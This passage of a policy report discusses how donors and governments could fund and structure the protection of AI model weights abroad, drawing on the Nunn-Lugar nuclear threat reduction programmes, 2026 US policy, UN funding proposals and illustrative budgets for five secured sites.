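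But owners had other reasons to take part. Colin Hill, a retired professor at the University of Southern California, told NTI that security rules for the caesium machines kept increasing and that X-ray machines brought less liability. The Department of Energy's *Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project* lists the end of that liability among the benefits. The results therefore don't show how many owners would have switched without the money, or how many would have taken the money without the rules. Probably the rules made the old machines a burden and the money made getting rid of them affordable.

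This would be harder to achieve with model weights. Removing a caesium machine ends the risk at that site, but a company that keeps releasing models always has weights to protect. The programme also took eleven years to reach 75%, while most leading models are out of date within a year. The hospitals were also in the same country as the government that regulated them and paid for the programme.

### Three ways to deliver the aid

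A donor could give money or equipment to the host government, provide security services directly to the developer, or pay part of the developer's security costs. The table shows how each arrangement would probably work for a private company abroad.

| | Grant to the government | Services to the developer | Cost-sharing with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can audit | The donor, if the government can make the company admit its auditors | The donor's specialists, who see what the company shows them | The donor, which checks the work and the receipts before it pays |
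| Who is liable for damage | The government can accept claims, as Russia did | Whoever the contract names, and both sides will want protection | The company, which hires the contractors |
| Who owns the equipment | The government, or the company if the government passes it on | The donor, if it lends any | The company |
| If the company is sold or fails | The government can enforce the terms or block the sale | The donor can leave at once, but the protection ends too | The donor recovers money only if the contract allows it |

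A grant to the government suits a model that the state owns, or a copy in a state data centre. If a company owns the weights, it should sign the agreement too, because the ministry may otherwise promise inspections that it has no power to arrange. The Pentagon's two failed plants in Russia show why donors should get a binding promise from whoever controls what the project needs.

Services are quicker to provide. A donor can warn a company about a hacking group or stage a test break-in within days, without transferring any money. But such help has little lasting effect, so it has to continue. The developer also has to let a foreign government's specialists see its weaknesses.

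Cost-sharing suits a company that has some money. It is slower, because the company has to raise its half, and it doesn't help a start-up that cannot pay in advance. The donor could deal with that by paying in stages, each after the company passes a test.

The sale or failure of the company is a bigger problem for donors protecting AI weights than it was for nuclear donors. When the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan was nearly bankrupt, the government could still decide what happened to its uranium. If an AI company goes bankrupt, its creditors will want to sell whatever it owns, and the weights may be its most valuable asset. An aid agreement would therefore have to say who may buy the weights and who must delete the remaining copies, as well as requiring the return of the donor's servers. A bankruptcy court may not hold the creditors to a private contract with a donor, but many governments can legally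 block a sale to a foreign buyer. This is a strong reason to include the government even when all the work happens at the company.

### Why help a company that could pay?

A company that loses its weights loses customers and its lead over competitors, so it has more reason to protect them than a Russian institute had to protect its uranium. It may still spend too little, because it ignores the harm to everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and that an upgrade costing $30 million a year lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. The upgrade would reduce the company's expected losses by $20 million a year, which is less than it costs, but it would reduce total expected losses by $100 million a year.

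- The company gains 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year, so it does not buy the upgrade.
- Everyone together gains 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year.
- If a donor pays the whole cost, it spends $30 million, although the company had reason to pay up to $20 million itself.
- If the donor pays half, each side spends $15 million and the company still gains.

If the theft would cost the company $4 billion, it would buy the upgrade anyway, and any aid would be a gift to its shareholders. The donor doesn't know the true figure, and the company has a reason to understate it. Cost-sharing limits the waste because a company that exaggerates its need still has to pay half.

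A developer that expects a grant next year also has less reason to pay for guards and encryption this year, and a competitor that has already paid for them gets nothing. A donor could reduce this problem by paying only for measures beyond those that the law or customers already require. For model weights, those measures are at the top of RAND's security scale, where specialists disagree most about what works.

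Competitors could also challenge the aid legally. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union generally bans state aid that favours particular companies if it threatens to distort competition and affects trade between member states, though the European Commission can approve exceptions. Free services can count as aid if they relieve a company of a cost it would normally bear. Small amounts are exempt. The treaty's national security exception covers arms and war material, which probably does not include a commercial chatbot. Under a separate regulation, the Commission can also investigate money from governments outside the EU, including American aid to a European developer.

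World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are probably less of an obstacle. The WTO's agreement on subsidies covers trade in goods, and a company that sells access to a model over a network is mostly selling a service. But the agreement bans subsidies that are conditional on buying domestic goods instead of imports, so a government could violate it by funding developers on condition that they buy local servers. A scheme open to every developer that meets published criteria would be easier to defend under either system than a grant to one company.

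Competition law can even restrict developers that want to help one another. American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting it only to companies that regularly publish the weights of capable models after independent safety checks. The public would get access to those models in return, but a donor worried about misuse might object to publishing the weights.

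### American help to AI companies in 2026

The US government chose to offer services to private developers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. The help could include warnings about threats, joint test attacks, staff vetting, research that companies cannot do alone, and better protection for data centres. President Trump compared the technical support to what the government already gives arms manufacturers.

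Three days earlier he had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving those models to other trusted partners. It also required officials to protect the companies' secrets and ruled out using the scheme to create compulsory licences.

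Neither document came with its own budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the executive order relies on existing funds, so it is unclear who will pay for some of the new work. The Pentagon's threat reduction programme started in much the same way in 1991 and spent little at first. A White House official said the testing scheme was ready by its 1 August deadline, according to *AI models are escaping their cages* from the Office of Rep. Lieu, but the government had still not published it by mid-October. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that data centres are also not officially designated critical infrastructure, a status that would bring federal help with their security.

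In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) call the security of leading American laboratories a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that taxpayers should pay. The security of American nuclear power stations is also a national concern, but federal rules make their private owners hire the guards.

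Developers also have reason to be careful about whom they let into their systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American secrets and spies on other countries, has a leading role in the testing scheme. In August its deputy director said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The Congressional Research Service warns that companies that take part may face probing questions about how they build their models, and that sensitive details kept on government computers could attract thieves. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. A company may therefore wonder whether an agency that learns about its systems in order to help will later use that knowledge to give it orders.

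A foreign company would have more reason than an American one to fear espionage if it let American intelligence agencies inspect its network. In the June memorandum that offered help to American developers, Trump also told those agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens American interests. Russian officials had similar fears of espionage in the 1990s. Civilian specialists or a contractor that both sides trust would be more acceptable, but they would know less about what the best state hackers can do.

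### Rules, insurance and borders

A law that obliges companies to protect their weights costs the public little and treats competitors alike. Illinois passed one in July 2026 that, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, requires large developers to guard their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. Such a duty works only if someone checks compliance and the penalty is large enough to deter violations, and a state that cannot afford security experts may not be able to afford inspectors either. The state may also have little influence over a foreign developer, which could refuse to keep a copy of its model there, although that would at least keep the weights safe.

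Insurance could help too, if insurers charged careless companies more. But a policy covers only what the company might lose or owe in court, so it gives the company no reason to prevent harm to outsiders unless the law makes it liable for that harm. Insurers also base their prices on past claims, and very few thefts of weights are known, so the risk is hard to price. Many cyber policies exclude attacks by states, which are the most capable thieves.

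Hardly any of the help governments offered in 2026 was for sites abroad. The June memorandum covers "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" and "our Nation's data centers", so a copy of an American model in a foreign data centre might qualify for help, but the building around it would not. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the unpublished testing scheme stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a host country's experts could find it harder to help protect a copy on their territory.

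The United States also has two programmes to finance AI projects abroad, the American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, describes their purpose as exporting and securing AI. But it also asks for new security guarantees in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, so it evidently thought the existing ones too weak.

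Published advice is the easiest kind of security aid to give to foreign developers. On 8 September, American security agencies described how Chinese companies were distilling American models, recommended ways to detect it, and called for sharing information with allied nations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Any developer can read such a warning without letting a foreign agency into its network, but a developer without security staff will have nobody to act on it.

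## How could weight security in less-resourced states be financed?

A few hundred million dollars would probably pay for weight security in less-resourced states for several years, because few of them seem to hold weights that need protecting. The most prominent new fund proposed in 2025 and 2026 was a United Nations fund for AI in poorer countries. The plan does not mention protecting weights, and the fund had no named donors as of late November 2026.

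### Few sites need the money today

A site needs outside money for weight security only if it holds a model better than those anyone can download and neither the state nor the model's owner can pay. Most countries have no site that meets the first condition. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers by their ability to develop and use AI. Countries in the top tier train their own large models. Those in the bottom tier have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little computing power and very few specialists, so they are unlikely to hold a leading model.

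The national model projects that are easiest to find belong to countries that can pay for their own security. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has its Falcon family of models, including one for the Emirati dialect, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). A model built for a local language can be very important at home and still fail the first test.

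Demand for aid is more likely to come from copies of foreign models. Copies in the data centres that American cloud companies run in middle-income countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa probably don't need aid, because those companies are among the richest in the world. Aid is more likely to be needed for copies that a developer licenses to a government or a local firm to run on its own machines. Nobody seems to have published a count of these, so the number of sites that need aid could be anywhere from none to a few dozen.

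Demand for this funding may grow if more countries build their own models. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron said that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But Guterres recommended that poorer countries adapt open-source and shared models instead of building new ones. If they take his advice, they could use far more AI without having many more weights to guard.

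If a valuable copy of the weights reached a poor country, local help would be scarce. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited World Development Report 2026 figures of 500 cyberattack response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. There are about 25 low-income countries, so that is roughly one team for every four.

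### What protection would cost

In an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, researchers behind RAND's security levels proposed a national programme to reach SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. They estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres owned by the US government would require "tens of billions" of dollars.

That figure covers the construction of whole data centres for the largest American models, so it is a poor guide to the cost of securing a small site abroad. The essay also recommends small pilot facilities that would run models without training them, which is closer to what a less-resourced state would need, but it gives no cost for them. SL2, which most experts agree on, consists largely of encryption, access records and guarded rooms. The Energy Department's nuclear work outside Russia had cost just under $9 million per building by 2006,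 which gives a rough idea of what a donor might pay for physical protection.

A donor may also be unable to give away the best technology. The essay recommends that Washington share anti-tampering methods with American chip makers, and acknowledges that the government has so far held some of them back. A government that hesitates to share these methods with its own companies is unlikely to install them in another country. For now, aid could realistically pay for SL2 and perhaps parts of SL3.

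### Funds and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The UN plan has moved slowly. In July 2025 Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, and soon afterwards, in a speech published by the United Nations, he announced talks with governments and possible funders. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI* (Berker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon.

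On 23 November, sixteen months after the proposal, Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Their declaration again sought about $3 billion in first commitments but named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Lack of attention does not explain the absence of donors, since 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

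Even with $3 billion, the fund Guterres described would not suit weight security. It would give countries basic computing, data, skills and models over two to four years, then close when it had met its goals, whereas a site that keeps receiving new models needs guards indefinitely. Guterres listed secure data storage among the basics but did not discuss the theft of models. The fund could still help at little cost by requiring any centre it pays for to reach SL2 before it receives a closed model.

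His report also contains financing ideas that a weight-security fund could borrow:

- **Bonds.** Donors sign binding pledges to a vaccine programme for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges. This nearly doubled the money available to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in the first five years. Bonds would suit the initial cost of securing a site better than its yearly bills, because they bring forward money that donors would otherwise have paid later.
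- **A voluntary levy.** Technology companies would give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Each $1 trillion of sales would raise $100 million to $500 million. A charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, but governments made that charge compulsory for passengers, whereas a company could leave the levy at any time.
- **Payment for results.** The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria releases money as countries meet agreed targets. A donor could do the same with security tests.

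The World Bank launched a cybersecurity trust fund in 2021, with Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as its first donors. A fund of this kind could pay for much of SL2 without a new mandate, because those measures are standard practice for any ministry that holds sensitive data. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, announced a global AI hub that would include development banks, though he described its purpose as tackling problems such as climate change and food security.

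Governments can make chip buyers pay for security by attaching conditions to exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that tied large foreign purchases of American AI chips to security requirements, but the Trump administration dropped it in May. That November the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions cost the exporter almost nothing, and the host country has a strong reason to comply because it wants more chips. They work less well for a country that can barely afford the chips, since each security requirement adds to the cost.

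Agreements between governments have so far offered poorer countries access to expertise without saying who would pay. In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, urging governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) mentions no funding for this. The signatories include likely donors, such as Germany and Canada, and countries that might ask for help, such as Kenya and Moldova. If they negotiate a treaty, its assistance clause will need to name a fund, or poorer members will depend on goodwill for the promised help.

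If anyone has proposed a Nunn–Lugar programme for model weights, the proposal is not well known. The IFP essay is almost as ambitious, but it concerns American sites. The US government's offers of help in 2026 also went to American companies, and Xinhua reported that President Trump told the General Assembly his country opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He could still support bilateral aid without contradicting himself, because Washington would decide where the money went.

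### Bilateral programme, club or agency

A donor that wants to protect weights abroad could copy any of the three nuclear arrangements. The table compares how they would probably work.

| | Bilateral programme | Pledging club | Voluntary agency fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast once the two governments have a legal agreement | Slow if every donor negotiates its own agreement | Slow to create, faster once it has staff and rules |
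| Predictability | Depends on one legislature and on relations between two governments | Large promises, uneven payments | Can save money for poor years, but donors restrict much of it |
| Access | The host may fear spying | Each donor has to negotiate it | The host may be more willing, but the model's owner may refuse |
| Fairness | The donor chooses its friends | States with few friends may get nothing | Any member can ask, though donors steer the money |
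| Exit | Either side can leave within months | Donors leave one by one | The agency stays even if the money stops |

Speed depends on which office runs a programme as well as on its design. In late 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American and British officials feared it might change its mind. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Global Security Engagement* (2009), the Pentagon said it could not spare aircraft because of its wars, so a small State Department fund leased planes and a cargo ship instead. The fund and the Pentagon's threat reduction programme both provided American bilateral aid, but when officials asked each to estimate the cost of destroying Libya's chemical weapons, the fund offered a lower price and a shorter schedule.

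Speed matters more for weights than it did for most nuclear material, because a leading model may be only about four months ahead of the best freely available ones. An agreement that takes two years to negotiate would come too late for the models that first worried the donor, though it would protect later models as long as the site kept receiving them.

Friendly relations make a bilateral programme more predictable, but they can end suddenly. After Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008, most high-level talks between Washington and Moscow stopped, but threat reduction work continued. The next month, after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan, China cancelled its security meetings with American officials. The National Academy attributed the difference between the Russian and Chinese responses to a "habit of cooperation" that Russia and the United States had developed over years of joint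 work. Most of that work still ended in 2014, so a donor should not count on such a habit.

The biggest difference between securing weights and securing uranium is who can be given access. Countries accept IAEA experts partly because the Agency belongs to all its members, including rivals. Hosts would have the same reason to accept an AI agency, but its staff might come from states that would like to steal the model. An American developer would be reluctant to let a team with Chinese or Russian members study how a foreign data centre guards its weights. The developer would probably prefer specialists from its own government, but the host might suspect them of spying.

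The host's suspicion also depends on which department pays. The National Academy found that the Pentagon could not work directly with Russia's health ministry, though it did work with health ministries in other countries. One private organisation told the Academy's committee that it preferred State Department money because the source of its funds affected how welcome it was abroad. A programme to protect weights should therefore keep its budget, as well as its staff, separate from intelligence agencies.

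Members of a pledging club need to consult each other before they act. In 1992 the United States promised Ukraine its own science centre for weapons scientists without first asking its partners. The European Union and Japan declined to join, and the EU reversed its decision only after several years. With good coordination, a small gift can bring in much larger ones. NTI offered $1 million towards the railway at the Shchuch'ye chemical weapons plant if others matched it, and Canada contributed about $35 million.

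For a handful of sites, a new agency would take more effort than it is worth. A bilateral agreement for each site, with a small fund at an existing development bank to pay the running costs, would be quicker to set up and would let several donors share the expense. If dozens of countries hosted valuable copies of model weights, the case for a permanent agency would be much stronger.

### A budget for five sites

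The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that five sites each need $20 million of building work and equipment, then $8 million a year for staff, monitoring and repairs. Donors pay the full $100 million for building work and equipment. They also pay all the running costs in the first year, 75% in the second, 50% in the third and 25% in the fourth.

| Year | Running costs | Donors' share | Donors pay | Hosts pay |
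|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | 100% | $40 million | $0 |
| 2 | $40 million | 75% | $30 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $40 million | 50% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 4 | $40 million | 25% | $10 million | $30 million |
| Total | $160 million | – | $100 million | $60 million |
| Each year after that | $40 million | 0% | $0 | $40 million |

Donors spend $200 million in total and hosts spend $60 million. Hosts then pay $40 million a year, or $8 million per site. These yearly figures leave out the replacement of worn-out equipment. If the $20 million of work at each site lasts ten years, the host should also save $2 million a year to replace it, which brings the yearly bill for the five sites to $50 million.

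The donors' share averages $50 million a year over the four years. The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund allotted €28 million, or about $30 million, in 2024, when 93 states had security plans that it might help with. Donors would therefore pay more per year for five data centres than the Fund allotted for the whole world. A finance minister would certainly make this comparison, although it isn't entirely fair, because the Fund mostly pays for advice and training, not for securing whole sites.

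Whether the programme is worth funding depends on how much harm a theft of the models would do. The programme costs all parties combined $260 million over four years, or $65 million a year. If a theft would cost the world $10 billion, the programme has to lower the yearly chance of one by at least 0.65 percentage points to be worth its cost. If the models are only slightly better than free ones and a theft would cost $1 billion, it has to lower that chance by 6.5 points, which may be more than the whole risk. In that case, donors should pay for remote access instead or not fund either.

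The schedule also shifts the cost to the party with the least reason to pay it. Suppose a theft would cost the world $10 billion, 2% of that loss would fall on the host, and security at the host's site lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point.

- The world gains 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year from each site's security.
- The host gains 0.01 × $200 million = $2 million a year, and from the fifth year it pays $8 million.

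A host that considers only its own losses would let the security lapse as soon as the donors left, but donors can deal with this in several ways.

Donors could keep paying indefinitely. A 75% share would cost them $30 million a year, about the same as the IAEA Fund's allotment for 2024, and each host would pay the $2 million that security is worth to it. This is the simplest option, but the donors' parliaments would have to approve the money every year.

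The agreement could also let the model's owner withhold new versions after a failed inspection. Once the Americans had installed alarms at a Russian institute, they had little to offer it for keeping them switched on. A country that hosts a copy of a leading model wants each new version, so every few months it would have a fresh reason to keep its security in order. This would probably do more to maintain security than any promise in a treaty, but it works only if the owner is willing to lose a customer, and the host may be able to turn to a rival supplier.

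Countries could also share sites. One proposal raised in the UN's discussions in 2026 is for countries in a region to share a pool of specialised chips. Suppose the five countries used one larger site that cost twice as much to build and run as each small one.

- Building it would cost $40 million instead of $100 million.
- Running it would cost $16 million a year instead of $40 million.
- There would be one copy to guard instead of five.

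The other four countries would have to trust the host not to cut them off or read their data. This is a serious obstacle, but a smaller one if all five own the site jointly or if the other four keep their most sensitive data at home.

### Advice from the nuclear field

By 2009 the National Academy had concluded that the original threat reduction programme needed a thorough redesign. Its committee wanted smaller projects in more countries, more partners outside government, and an end to what it called the United States' "paternalistic approach" to recipients.

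Its most useful advice for weight security is that planning for the donor's departure should begin with the first agreement, and that the host should help write the plan. The American agreements with Russia had no clause that raised Russia's share of the costs as its economy recovered. The five-site schedule raises the hosts' share every year whatever happens to their economies, so a recession in the third year could leave guards unpaid. An agreement could instead link the host's share to its income and set a date for reviewing it.

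The committee also pointed out that nobody had properly counted Russia's in-kind contributions. In the five-site example, a host that supplies the building, electricity and guards may already be covering a large part of the $8 million a year. If donors record this, they can more easily defend the aid at home, and the host can more easily present itself as a partner. The committee also suggested that an Iraqi team trained to destroy chemical weapons could later help other countries in the Middle East. Similarly, the staff of the first secured data centre could train those at the next one.

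The committee recommended less bureaucracy because slow procedures had kept the Pentagon out of most of the work in Libya. But the Pentagon lost its money on the rocket-fuel plant because it checked too little. A donor could start quickly and still check the work by agreeing on standard terms before any project exists and paying for results afterwards. Most of the checking would then happen when the work is done, without delaying the start.

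Thirty years after the 1991 law, Nunn and his co-authors at NTI proposed a different approach called Cooperative Risk Management and Reduction. The old programme worked when both sides agreed that a weapon or material was unnecessary and should be given up. By then, most of the easy removals were done. More than 50 countries had held weapons-usable material in 1991 and only 22 still did, most of which had weapons programmes or faced serious obstacles to giving the material up. The new approach would also cover things the owner finds useful and intends to keep, such as a medical reactor that runs on highly enriched uranium.

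Weights fit this description better than they fit the original programme, because a host intends to keep using its model. Nunn and his co-authors also wanted the United States to treat other countries as equals, with Americans serving as "cheerleaders and consultants, rather than donors and managers". That may suit a country like Japan or Brazil, but it would not help a state that cannot afford $8 million a year. A donor would have to keep paying for such a state's security, even if it stopped managing the work.

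Both studies advise donors and hosts to agree on measures of success before work begins. The National Academy thought the number of locks and alarms mattered less than whether an institute planned, trained and practised against intruders and dishonest staff. Nunn and his colleagues warned that there might be no clear way to measure progress.

Donors can demand stricter security tests for model weights than for nuclear material. A test theft of real plutonium would be dangerous and politically impossible, but hired testers can try to copy a file of random numbers, as large as the model, stored at the site. The IFP essay recommends attacks of this kind every three months on important American systems, including attempts that start with an employee's password. The tests would show whether the testers got the file out, how long they took and whether anyone noticed. The donor and the host could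 agree in advance that the details will stay secret and that the donor will release the next payment when the site passes.
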